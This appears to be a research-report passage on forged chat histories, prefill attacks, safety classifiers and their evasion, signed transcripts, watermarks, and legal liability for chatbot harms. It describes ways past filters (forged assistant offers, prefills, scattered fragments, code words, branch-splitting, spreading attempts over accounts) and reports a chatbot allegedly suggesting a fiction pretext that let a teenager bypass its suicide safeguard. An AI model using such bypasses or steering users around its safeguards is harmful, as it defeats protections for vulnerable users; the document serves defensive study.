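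A conversation also loses reasoning when it switches models. No other model can read reasoning from Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, so a conversation that moves from either of them to Opus 5.5 continues without it. The visible text remains, and if the conversation moves back, the original model can use its old reasoning again unless the developer deleted it. When a safety filter on Fable 5.2 declines a request and a fallback model takes over, that model also works without Fable's reasoning.

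A conversation moved to another company's chatbot is harder to verify, because one company can't check tags made with another's secret key. Companies could instead use digital signatures, which anyone can verify with a published key. But a valid signature would show only that some company's model wrote the reply. A user could get a compliant answer from a less cautious model and present the signed reply to a stricter one. To prevent this, the signature would have to name the model, and the receiving service would have to decide which models' replies to accept.

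Handwritten examples conflict most clearly with verification, since no model produced them. A service that rejects untagged assistant messages would reject the "Who's there?" in OpenAI's knock-knock example. Developers could put their examples in the prompt instead, as Anthropic recommends. The service could also accept them under a separate role, such as "example", so that they aren't presented to the model as its own earlier replies. The model's developer would have to train it to treat that role differently, and the results on role confusion suggest that a new label might not be enough if the text still sounds like the model.

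## Filters that judge the content whoever wrote the history

Even if a service verifies every message in a history, the model may still write a harmful reply. Many services therefore also run a classifier, a separate program that reads requests or replies and estimates how likely they are to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the service blocks the message.

### Judging a conversation instead of continuing it

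The classifier is often a language model too, but forged text that misleads the chatbot needn't mislead the classifier, mainly because the text appears in a different position in the classifier's prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic made by training versions of Claude to give verdicts. The input filter receives the user's text inside a template that explains the classification task, and the next token it generates is the verdict. A forged promise to help is therefore part of the text under review, and the user can't write the start of the verdict. The forgery may even make the request look worse, since an assistant message offering something dangerous is itself suspicious.

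For any history h, the chance that harm reaches the user is

P(harmful reply | h) × P(filter misses it | harmful reply, h).

Suppose a prefill raises the share of harmful replies from 1% to 90%, and the filter misses 5% of them. Then 4.5% of all replies are harmful and reach the user, compared with 90% without the filter. Even if the history defeats refusal training completely, the share of replies that are harmful and reach the user can't exceed the filter's miss rate. A service could build a guarantee on this only if the miss rate stayed low for every history, and published miss rates are only averages over collections of attacks.

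### What each placement can catch

A customer of the bookshop chatbot, which must not reveal how novels end, forges an assistant message offering to name the murderer and replies "yes". A filter that reads only the last message finds nothing to block. A filter that reads the whole history can find the offer and block the request before the model writes anything. A filter on the output can stop "The murderer is the gardener" as it appears, whatever the history contains.

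A filter that reads only the model's own tokens can miss a violation when the customer supplies the start of the reply, known as a prefill. If the customer writes "The murderer is the" and the model adds "gardener", the filter receives only "gardener", which is harmless by itself. The 2025 research that adapted openings to each target found that conventional content filters were of limited use against prefills, and that a detector that compared the request with the supplied opening was more effective.

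| What the user does | Filter on the last message | Filter on the request and history | Filter on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords the question | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Can still recognise the answer |
| Regenerates the reply | Judges the same text again | Judges the same text again | Judges new text each time |
| Forges an offer and accepts it | Misses it | Can find the offer | Can recognise the answer |
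| Prefills the reply | Misses it | Works if it also reads the opening | Works if it reads the opening and continuation together |
| Deletes an earlier refusal | No effect | Loses a clue | No effect |

Regeneration remains a problem for output filters, because every new reply is another chance for the filter to make a mistake.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested existing filters on requests and replies, using 417 harmful prompts and ten kinds of attack. Nearly every kind of attack could be detected by at least one filter, but individual filters differed widely. One attack disguises the request as a coding task with scrambled text. When it was used against Llama 3.1 8B, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 5% of the requests and 24% of the replies, and 76% of attempts passed both checks. Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, flagged 56% of the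 requests and 61% of the replies, and 20% of attempts passed both. Without filters, the attack succeeded only 38% of the time, so many of the replies that passed were probably harmless. A company that ran every filter at once would also get every filter's false alarms.

### Stopping a reply partway through

Anthropic's method starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A model without refusal training writes examples of both, and Anthropic trains the filters on these examples and on translated, reworded and disguised versions of them.

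The output filter gives a score after every token, predicting whether the complete reply will be harmful. If z_s is the raw score at token s and σ is a function that converts it to a probability, the filter's estimate after t tokens is

max σ(z_s), taken over all s ≤ t.

The estimate can only rise, so a harmless passage later in the reply doesn't cancel an alarm. This suits a service that can stop a reply but can't take back what the user has already read. The service must also stop the reply promptly. During testing, a bug let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had raised an alarm, and one participant's report looked like a complete success until Anthropic found the cause.

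About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total attacking the first version. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on nearly all of ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of them reported getting answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, this version would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's app, too much for a usable product.

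Sharma and colleagues then replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts with different protections. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and ordinary refusal training lowered that only to 14%. Adding the input filter lowered it to 2%, and using both filters lowered it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low probably because attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the filters.

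A second version used smaller filters and covered chemical weapons. On a separate set of automated attacks, the success rate fell from 86% to below 5%. The filters refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The false refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions.

### Reading the request and the reply together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Anthropic, describes two ways past this pair of filters. In the first, attackers scattered fragments of a harmful question through a long, harmless document and had the model reassemble it. In the second, they told the model to use innocent code words in its answer, so that the reply made sense only alongside the request. One filter checked only the request and the other only the reply, so neither had enough information to recognise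 the harm.

An exchange classifier judges the request first, then judges the reply as the model writes it, taking the request into account. This also suits forged histories, because the classifier can use what the forged message offered to interpret a short answer.

Running a large classifier on every token takes a lot of compute, so later versions first use a check that needs less. The latest uses a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that the chatbot has already computed. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the service combines the two scores. In the table, a serious weakness means an attack that got the chatbot to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Compute is given relative to the first system, which used separate input and output filters.

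| System | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses found | Attackers' queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. The exchange classifier had less than half as many weaknesses per query as the separate filters, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time if the two systems were equally robust. The three systems that read both sides provide better evidence, with eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries between them, although the target questions and rewards changed between campaigns.

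No participant found a universal jailbreak for the last two systems. Experts outside the bounty programme found some universal jailbreaks for the third, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### The missing test of forged histories

None of these results measures how well a filter withstands forged assistant messages. The closest attack is many-shot jailbreaking, which uses hundreds of invented exchanges. Sharma and colleagues included related attacks in their automated tests, and they note that no attacker succeeded with many-shot jailbreaking, even though it works on unguarded models. None of the ten attacks that Xin and colleagues tested uses a forged conversation, although one of them, Crescendo, builds up a real one.

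Cunningham and colleagues don't mention prefill or forged turns. Their attackers used the developer interface, which normally accepts both for those Claude models, so some may well have tried them. The count of weaknesses would include any successful forgery, but it doesn't measure how many people tried.

This test matters most for the probe because it depends on the activations of the model under attack, whereas a separate classifier processes the conversation independently. In earlier experiments, a long prefill weakened the signals of harm and refusal in those activations. If the probe's score stays too low, the second classifier never receives the conversation. However, Kwon, and separately Zhang and colleagues, could still detect harm in the activations of models that had received a prefill. A test with forged turns and prefills of different lengths would show how far these findings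 apply to the probe.

### Filters on current Claude models

Claude Fable 5.2 runs safety classifiers that cover several categories of request. When a classifier declines a request, the developer's program receives a refusal as the reason for stopping, along with the category. According to Anthropic's migration guide, developers can have the service automatically retry declined requests on Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, except for attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning.

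Retrying on another model makes a false alarm less harmful, because an honest user may still get an answer. But the second model receives the conversation's text, including any forged messages, and its own training and safeguards must handle them. Anthropic accepts that risk for models it considers suitable for the request.

### Counting attempts across an account

A filter that reads one history can't detect the replies and refusals a user has discarded, but a service that counts requests by account can.

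Cunningham and colleagues estimated how hard people had attacked their filters by counting queries only from users who had more than 5% of their requests refused. They assumed the other users were using the programme for something else. In ordinary traffic, the newest system refused 0.05% of requests, a hundredth of that threshold.

Such a gap makes even a crude rule effective. Suppose a service reviews any account with at least three refusals in 200 requests. If refusals are independent, the rule flags 99.7% of accounts with a 5% refusal rate and about one in 6,500 accounts with a 0.05% rate. In practice, false alarms cluster on particular people. A chemistry teacher whose harmless questions trigger the filter 1% of the time would have about a one-in-three chance of being reviewed.

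The rule also depends on something triggering the filter, which may never happen if someone retries a harmless-looking step until they get the response they want. The service would therefore have to count regenerations and edits too, but novelists and programmers also produce many of these. An attacker can also spread the attempts over many accounts, as companies copying Claude's reasoning reportedly did.

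How much privacy users lose depends on what the service keeps. A count of refusals per account reveals little about a user, but a reviewer can't use it to tell the chemistry teacher from someone planning an attack. To do that, the reviewer has to read the conversations, including branches the user thought they had discarded. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for Fable 5.2, which would allow such comparisons over a month. A service that keeps nothing can check each request as it arrives, but it can't detect that the same person has asked fifty times.

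### Answers in pieces and questions with two purposes

When attackers hide or split their requests, the model usually performs worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to a difficult science test on which Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%. Its score fell to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce performance less.

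A user can also split a request by asking for one part of an answer, then editing the question to ask for the next part. Each branch contains a single harmless-looking part, so an exchange classifier never receives two of them together. A reviewer could connect the parts only with a record of all the branches, and would still need to recognise what they add up to.

Long tasks still favour the defender. Sharma and colleagues model a dangerous project as N steps and, based on their most successful attacker, assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. The chance of getting detailed answers to all steps of a ten-step project is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model also assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, but their data contradict this. Four reports met the half-detail standard on the hardest of their ten questions, and more than 30 met it on the easiest. An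 attacker could also get the missing steps from a textbook or another chatbot.

In other subjects, the harm depends on what the user intends. A request to find the weak point in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief. More context won't show which it is if the user can edit that context, since they can add a message in which the assistant confirms their credentials. Anthropic handles part of this outside the conversation by offering Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, only to organisations that pass a verification programme, such as the one for cybersecurity. A forged message can't verify an account, although a verified organisation may still employ someone with bad intentions.

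People who run an open-weight model themselves can remove any filter, but a company that hosts such a model for others can add a probe with almost no extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

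## Proving who wrote what in a disputed transcript

Training and filters reduce harmful replies but don't eliminate them. When someone complains about a reply, or prosecutors rely on a chat, the people judging the case need to know which words the model wrote and what conversation history it was answering. The copy they receive often can't establish either.

Anyone can edit a screenshot or change the text in a web browser before taking it, and an app with editable replies lets them do so at the press of a button. An exported conversation is often a plain file that anyone can change in a text editor. A user can't easily alter the page behind a sharing link, because it is stored on the provider's server, but the provider can. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, describe these weaknesses and add that providers alone control how they store and present histories, so a user who disputes the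 provider's copy has little evidence against it.

An accurate transcript may still be incomplete. If a user regenerates a reply twice, the model has written three answers to the same history. A transcript of the branch on the screen leaves out the other two, along with the original wording of any question the user edited. From that branch alone, a reader can't tell whether the model answers that way every time or did so once in fifty tries.

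### Edited replies in the Garcia case

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs a role-play app, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had exchanged romantic and sexual messages with one of its characters. According to CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*, Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, said that the user had edited several of the character's replies "to make them explicit" and had written the most graphic ones himself. Ruoti's statement was about the sexual messages, not the final conversation before Setzer's death.

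In written testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) described sexually explicit messages that her son "received from chatbots". The two accounts may refer to different messages, so they don't necessarily conflict. To find out, someone would have to compare each reply as the model first wrote it with the version in the final transcript.

Character.AI was best placed to prove who wrote what because it ran the service, but it was also the defendant. Garcia had a partial copy of the conversations. *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025) reports that she reset her son's password, entered his account and recovered some of the exchanges. Setzer could edit the character's replies, and technically anyone else logged in to the account could too. The company could change whatever it had stored.

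The app marks edited replies with an "edited" label, according to Michigan Public (2024). Lawyers for two other minors, in a separate suit, said that none of the chat logs they cited had been edited. A label is useful only if it survives copying, and by itself it doesn't show what the model originally wrote. It also doesn't show whether an edit influenced later replies, and TechCrunch reports that the app's bots took a user's edits into account in later replies. An unedited reply could therefore be explicit partly because the user had made an earlier one explicit.

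The order of messages matters even when nobody has edited the transcript. In another case involving Character.AI, a mother named Montoya told CBS News that her daughter had never initiated the sexual conversations. An isolated reply can't confirm or refute that.

Character.AI later decided to stop minors from editing replies (OODA Loop, *character ai has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*). The parties in the Garcia case agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit before trial (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026), so no jury decided who wrote the disputed messages.

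### Questions as evidence of intent

In *United States v. Rinderknecht*, prosecutors were more interested in what the user had typed. They charged Jonathan Rinderknecht with starting a fire on 1 January 2025 that later became the deadly Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. According to *Prosecutors used ChatGPT logs as evidence in the Palisades fire trial*, their evidence included his question "Why am I so angry all the time?" and a screen recording in which he asked ChatGPT whether someone could be blamed for a fire. MCAC's *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI* (2026) reports an agent's testimony that, shortly after investigators served a search warrant, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT how to delete video messages from iCloud.

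In Jonathan Rinderknecht's first trial over the Palisades Fire, Judge Anne Hwang told jurors that the ChatGPT records could show motive, state of mind or intent, but were not evidence of the central arson claims (California Insider, *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant’s State of Mind*). That jury deadlocked, with ten members favouring acquittal (Ding and Weber, 2026, *10 jurors said Palisades Fire suspect isn't guilty*). A second jury convicted him on 20 November 2026 (Phillips and Johnson, 2026, *Verdict reached in retrial over deadly California wildfire arson case*). Jurors cited his testimony as key evidence (Eastman, 2026, *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial*), so it is unclear how much the ChatGPT records mattered.

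OpenAI stored the ChatGPT conversations and could have changed its copy. Rinderknecht could edit his questions or delete conversations, but ChatGPT gives users no general way to rewrite its replies. The screen recording was a separate file that anyone who had it could have altered. If a company's log and a separate recording agree, that is fairly strong evidence that the transcript is genuine, because someone would have had to falsify both in the same way.

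The exact wording matters when a question is evidence of intent. Fox News' *Palisades arson trial begins* mentions screenshots of a question about whether a cigarette could start a fire. This may be the same message as the one in the screen recording, but asking what can start a fire is weaker evidence of intent than asking who gets the blame.

ChatGPT's replies were relevant too. Rinderknecht repeatedly asked for images of a burning city and cursed at the chatbot when it objected that the scenes were too violent, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026). If a user edited the request after each objection, the final branch would contain only the last request and its image, not the objections.

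### A record that both sides sign

Xing and colleagues designed the Verifiable Conversation Transcript (VCT) for disputes like these. It requires publicly verifiable signatures from both the user and the provider. Secret-key tags let a provider check a history, but they wouldn't settle a dispute with the provider, because it can compute a valid tag for any text.

The basic unit is a question together with its answer. For each pair, VCT computes a hash, a short fingerprint of some data:

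hash = H(parent hash, question, answer, model settings, file details, time).

Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. The parent hash is the hash of the previous pair in the branch, so the last hash in a branch depends on every pair before it.

VCT then reduces the whole conversation to one hash, called a Merkle root. It takes the last hash of every branch, combines them in pairs to make new hashes, and repeats until one is left. The same procedure combines the roots of all the user's conversations into an account root. Changing any message changes the account root, but proving that a conversation belongs to the account takes only a few hashes. For an account with 100 conversations, the proof was 256 bytes long.

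After each reply, the server computes the new account root, signs it and sends it to the user's device with the hashes needed to check it. The device starts from the last root it accepted, confirms that adding the new pair produces the new root, and adds the user's signature. The server verifies that signature and stores the update, after which neither side can alter the record without the other's key.

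### How a regenerated reply stays in the record

Suppose a hotel guest asks a chatbot about breakfast and gets an answer. The question and answer together have the hash h₁. The guest then asks to keep the room until 2 p.m., and the chatbot says this costs £30. This second pair has the hash h₂.

The guest regenerates the reply, and this time the chatbot waives the fee. VCT leaves the £30 reply in place and starts a second branch from h₁ with a new pair, whose hash is h₃. The guest then asks for confirmation and gets it, which adds another pair to the second branch, with hash h₄.

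| Step | Last hash of each branch | Conversation root |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot quotes £30 | h₂ | h₂ |
| The guest regenerates and the chatbot waives the fee | h₂ and h₃ | H(h₂, h₃) |
| The guest gets a confirmation | h₂ and h₄ | H(h₂, h₄) |

If the guest presented the second branch as the entire conversation, its root would be h₄, which doesn't match the signed record. The hotel couldn't hide the waiver either, because a record containing only the first branch would have the root h₂. The record shows that the guest got the free offer on the second try, but it doesn't determine which price applies.

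Deleting a conversation also leaves a record. VCT replaces the conversation's root with a hash of a deletion marker, the old root and the time, and the server can then remove the text. If a user deleted a chat after receiving a search warrant, the record would show when they deleted it but not what it contained. If a full copy turned up later, an examiner could check it against the old root.

The system can also detect when a provider shows different histories on a user's phone and laptop. The two devices update and then compare their signed account roots. If the roots differ, the provider's signatures are evidence that it did this.

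### Authentic excerpts that mislead

People usually want to share part of a conversation, not their whole account. In VCT, the user selects some pairs, and the server proves that they belong to the signed account. The server then links only those pairs into a new chain, and both sides sign its last hash. A recipient can check the excerpt without trusting the provider's website, and the excerpt remains valid even if the user later deletes the original.

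The new chain has no link to the pairs the user left out. Suppose a guest asks whether late checkout is available, then whether the rooms have wifi, then "Is that free?", and the chatbot answers yes each time. If the guest shares only the first and last pairs, the excerpt appears to promise free late checkout, and it carries valid signatures from both sides.

Xing and colleagues say that a recipient can detect omissions, but this applies only to pairs removed after signing. The hotel would have to produce the whole conversation to correct a misleading excerpt. A better version could mark each gap in an excerpt, so the recipient would know that something was missing without seeing what it was.

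### What it costs and what it leaves open

Xing and colleagues tested a Python prototype on one computer. For an account with 20 conversations, they compared very short placeholder messages with pairs of about 21 KB.

| Measurement | Very short messages | About 21 KB per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | 7 KB | 2.3 MB |
| Hashes, signatures and related data | 20.9 KB | 20.9 KB |
| Extra storage relative to the text | 299% | 0.9% |
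| Time to record a change to one conversation | 1.7–1.8 ms | 8.5–9.1 ms |
| Time to merge changes from several devices | 4.4 ms | 58.3 ms |

The 0.9% figure depends on long messages. Each answer in that test was about 16 KB, or well over 2,000 words of English. The security data takes up roughly 200 bytes per pair, so the overhead for a 1 KB exchange would be about 20%, which is still little storage. The times don't include the network or the model, and the storage test didn't cover years of use, during which old signed records would pile up.

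VCT as published would not have settled the Garcia dispute. It can record new messages, regenerated replies, edited questions and deleted conversations, but not a user's rewrite of a reply. An app that allows such rewrites would need an additional operation that keeps the original reply and records the new text as the user's. The fields that Xing and colleagues list for each pair also omit the system prompt, which in a role-play app may describe the character's personality. A provider would have to add it to preserve all of the model's input.

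A signature identifies a key rather than the person typing, so someone who borrows an unlocked phone could produce a conversation with the owner's signature. The design also doesn't cover replacing stolen keys. A user could modify the app to leave an unwelcome reply unsigned, and the provider would then need another log to prove what the model wrote.

Users can't adopt VCT by themselves, because the provider has to run the protocol and sign every update. Some providers may be reluctant to create evidence that plaintiffs could use against them.

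### What a watermark could add

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to text as the model writes it. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding few tokens to divide the vocabulary into two halves at every step, then makes tokens from one half, called green tokens, slightly more likely. Someone with the key can later count the green tokens. In ordinary text, about half the tokens are green. If 130 tokens in a 200-token passage are green, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is roughly one in 70,000.

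Watermarking a chatbot's output could help in a dispute over edited replies, because a long passage that the user wrote would not carry the watermark. Short messages are much harder to test. If the watermark favors half of the possible tokens at each step, 20 tokens of unwatermarked text would include at least 13 favored ones 13% of the time by chance. A user can also delete the "not" from "late checkout is not free" and leave the watermark in the rest of a long reply almost intact.

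A missing watermark proves little, since another program can reword the text and people who run open-weight models can switch the watermark off. A clear watermark is good evidence that a particular provider's model wrote most of a passage, but it doesn't show what the user asked for, because the pattern depends on a few nearby tokens and not on the whole conversation. A guest could ask a hotel's chatbot for a short story in which a receptionist waives a fee, then copy out the receptionist's speech and present it as a real offer. If the speech was long enough, the watermark would correctly show that the chatbot's model wrote it.

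A provider could also encode a conversation number in the pattern. This would require longer passages, and an investigator would still need a trustworthy record to match the number against.

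## Who is responsible for an output the user steered

An agreed transcript shows who wrote each message, but not who is responsible for the harm. If a user forges a message in which the model offers dangerous instructions, then replies "yes", the user has written a few lines and the model may have written two pages. Xing and colleagues point out that courts and regulators have begun to use chat records to decide such questions. People give four answers: the user is responsible, the model's developer is, the company running the app is, or all three share responsibility according to what each controlled and knew.

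These answers conflict less than they seem to, because "responsible" can mean guilty of a crime, required to pay compensation or obliged to fix the problem. A burglar is guilty even if the alarm was faulty, and the alarm company may still owe the homeowner money.

### The user wrote the decisive words

One view is that the user is the author of a reply they steered, and the model is only a tool. Someone who forges a message, or regenerates a reply twenty times, wanted the result and worked for it. They have usually also accepted terms of use that forbid bypassing the safeguards.

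OpenAI used part of this argument in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about methods and drawn him away from his family. OpenAI answered in November that the causes could include "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as Cuthbertson reported in *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claiming he violated terms and conditions* (2025). According to Gizmodo, the company said Adam had broken rules against using ChatGPT without parental permission, using it for suicide or self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. TechSpot adds that OpenAI cited a clause limiting how far users may rely on the chatbot's output.

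OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It says the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Carrier Management (2025) reports. There is some support for this in the earlier *First Amended Complaint*, where Raine and Raine allege that ChatGPT offered to treat a question about suicide methods as research for a piece of writing. When it hesitated over a more specific question, Adam said he was building a character, and it answered. If that account is right, he got past the safeguard with ordinary messages and an excuse the chatbot had suggested. In *Our approach to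 mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says that the family's original complaint quoted the chats selectively, that OpenAI submitted the transcripts under seal, and that the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

The argument fits OpenAI's dispute with The New York Times better, because there the user was trying to produce a particular output. The Times sued in December 2023 and showed ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI responded that the newspaper may have "intentionally manipulated prompts" and picked its examples from many attempts. OpenAI added in the same statement, which Columbia Journalism Review quotes, that deliberately making its models repeat articles breaks its terms of use.

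In a court filing the next month, OpenAI said the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products by exploiting a bug, trying tens of thousands of times and uploading specific articles. "Normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way," it wrote, according to Axios' *OpenAI says NYT "hacked" ChatGPT to produce allegedly infringing results* (2024). The Times answered that typing the first few words or sentences of an article had been enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). That method works because the model tends to continue the text it is given, which is also why prefill works.

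The court has not ruled on whether such prompting makes the user responsible. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to copyright infringement by their users, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling didn't endorse the Times's account of its prompts. In August 2026 the court permanently dismissed the newspapers' claims that the companies had materially contributed to users' infringement. The newspapers had already agreed to drop those claims against OpenAI, ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reports. The dismissal helps the companies on copyright, but it doesn't cover claims about their own copying and has no direct bearing on responsibility for injuries.

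The terms of use are the weakest part of the case against the user. OpenAI's rule against bypassing safeguards shows that it expected people to try, so it is hard to call the use unforeseeable. Under California's standard jury instructions, a manufacturer that blames misuse must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it could not reasonably have been foreseen by the manufacturer. Minors in California can generally disaffirm their contracts, and a stranger whom a user injures never agreed to the terms.

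The user's forged words also aren't always decisive. In the FAR.AI tests, DeepSeek-R1 answered most of the harmful requests when someone just kept asking, while Kimi-K2-Thinking rarely did so without a forged opening. Two people who type the same forgery into different models could therefore contribute very different amounts to the result.

### The developer knew about the weakness

Developers decide how to train and test a model and when to release it. By March 2025 they had little excuse for being surprised by forged messages, because Microsoft had published the Context Compliance Attack on its security blog, along with a tool that reproduces it and two ways for commercial services to prevent it.

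The Raines' claims depend on this kind of knowledge, though about ordinary conversations. They argue that under California law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. They say consumers don't expect safety features to "degrade" during normal use, and that OpenAI had admitted this happens in long conversations. They also accuse the company of failing to warn people how easily users could get around the safeguards.

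According to Raine and Raine, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, yet no safeguard ended the conversations. They say OpenAI automatically ended conversations when users requested copyrighted material. If they prove this, it would show that a stronger intervention was technically possible.

But the family also calls the focus on long conversations a distraction. It says the main failure was that OpenAI deliberately weakened its rules. In May 2024 the company allegedly replaced outright refusal on self-harm with instructions that included never to "change or quit the conversation", and in February 2025 it removed the subject from its list of disallowed content. If a developer relaxes a safeguard, it has a weak case for blaming a user who gets past it.

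State governments have focused on what OpenAI told the public. Eight attorneys general sued the company in separate state courts on 14 October 2026. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and also that some guardrails are easy to circumvent, according to Bernard and Hendrix in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Florida had already sued in June. Its attorney general's *Complaint* (2026) alleges deceptive practices and a public nuisance, and seeks to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) also lists product liability and negligence claims.

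OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that it has "industry-leading" protections for different ages and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

Blaming the user is a weaker defence against a claim of misleading advertising, because the court asks whether the company's statement was misleading, regardless of who steered a particular reply. A developer that has tested its model only on genuine conversation histories can honestly report that result. But it risks such a claim if it calls the model safe in general while knowing that forged histories change the model's behaviour.

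But foreseeability can't be enough by itself. Knife makers can foresee stabbings, and few people think they should pay for them. OpenAI makes a related argument in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The Florida Attorney General announced that the state's prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation after reading the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT.

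What separates a careless developer from a knife maker is usually an affordable precaution. American judges sometimes express this as an inequality, which comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a check on repeated retries costs $2 million a year and would prevent one death every four years on average. If a court values the loss at $10 million, the expected saving is $2.5 million a year, so the company should have added the check. If it would prevent one death every ten years, the saving is only $1 million, and leaving it out isn't negligent by this test. Researchers have measured how often models give harmful answers, but not how often those answers lead to injuries, so a court would have to estimate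 P from thin evidence.

### The company running the app chose what users can edit

The company that runs an app often rents its model from someone else. The app company decides whether users can rewrite a character's lines, how many times they can regenerate a reply, how it checks their age and which filters it adds. It may also be the only company that can connect a user's attempts over time.

The Garcia suit against Character.AI tested part of this argument before it settled. The company said the user had edited some of the messages. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. Under that distinction, an edit button is part of the app's design, even if the words a user types with it are not. A court could therefore examine, without deciding who wrote each line, whether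 a company should have given the button to a 14-year-old.

Officials have also pressed companies to act when the users' bad intentions were obvious. In January 2026, 35 attorneys general demanded that xAI take stronger measures against sexually explicit images that users made with its chatbot Grok of people who had not consented, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. xAI both develops Grok and runs the app, so the episode doesn't show which role mattered more to the attorneys general.

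California's companion chatbot act, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, places duties on the operator, defined as anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to Californians. The operator must maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, and people injured by a violation can sue. A role-play company can't avoid these duties by showing that another company trained the model.

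An app company can fairly object that it didn't create the weakness. It can't retrain a model it rents, and it may have relied on the model developer's description of how the model behaves. Removing the edit button would also mainly affect people who write fiction, since a determined attacker can sign up for API access and write the whole history there. In that case the attacker is both the app's operator and its user, so there is no separate app company to hold responsible.

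### Sharing responsibility by control and knowledge

A court can divide responsibility among the parties. In California, a jury can reduce an injured person's compensation by that person's share of the fault, even in a product liability case. If an injured user's loss is $1 million and the jury assigns the user 30% of the fault, the award falls to $700,000.

A California law from 2025, AB 316, preserves this approach for AI. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. But the defendant can present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so OpenAI can argue that a user misused ChatGPT.

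Supporters of shared responsibility argue that it gives each party a reason to take the precautions that only that party can take. The developer can train the model on tampered conversations, the app company can limit editing, and the user can leave the safeguards alone. The developer of an open-weight model may know far more about the weakness than the person who downloads the model, but can't intervene after the download. Its responsibility would concern what it did earlier, such as how it tested the model, what it told people about the results, and whether it should have released the weights.

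In practice, three parties can spend years blaming one another. A bereaved family would have to prove what each company knew, mostly from records those companies hold. Percentages of fault are also hard to defend, since no measurement distinguishes 30% from 40%. Courts can let the family collect the full amount from any one of the liable companies, which can then recover the others' shares. This protects the family, but a small app company may have to pay for a large developer's mistake until it can recover the money.

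### Foreseeable misuse in European law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence.

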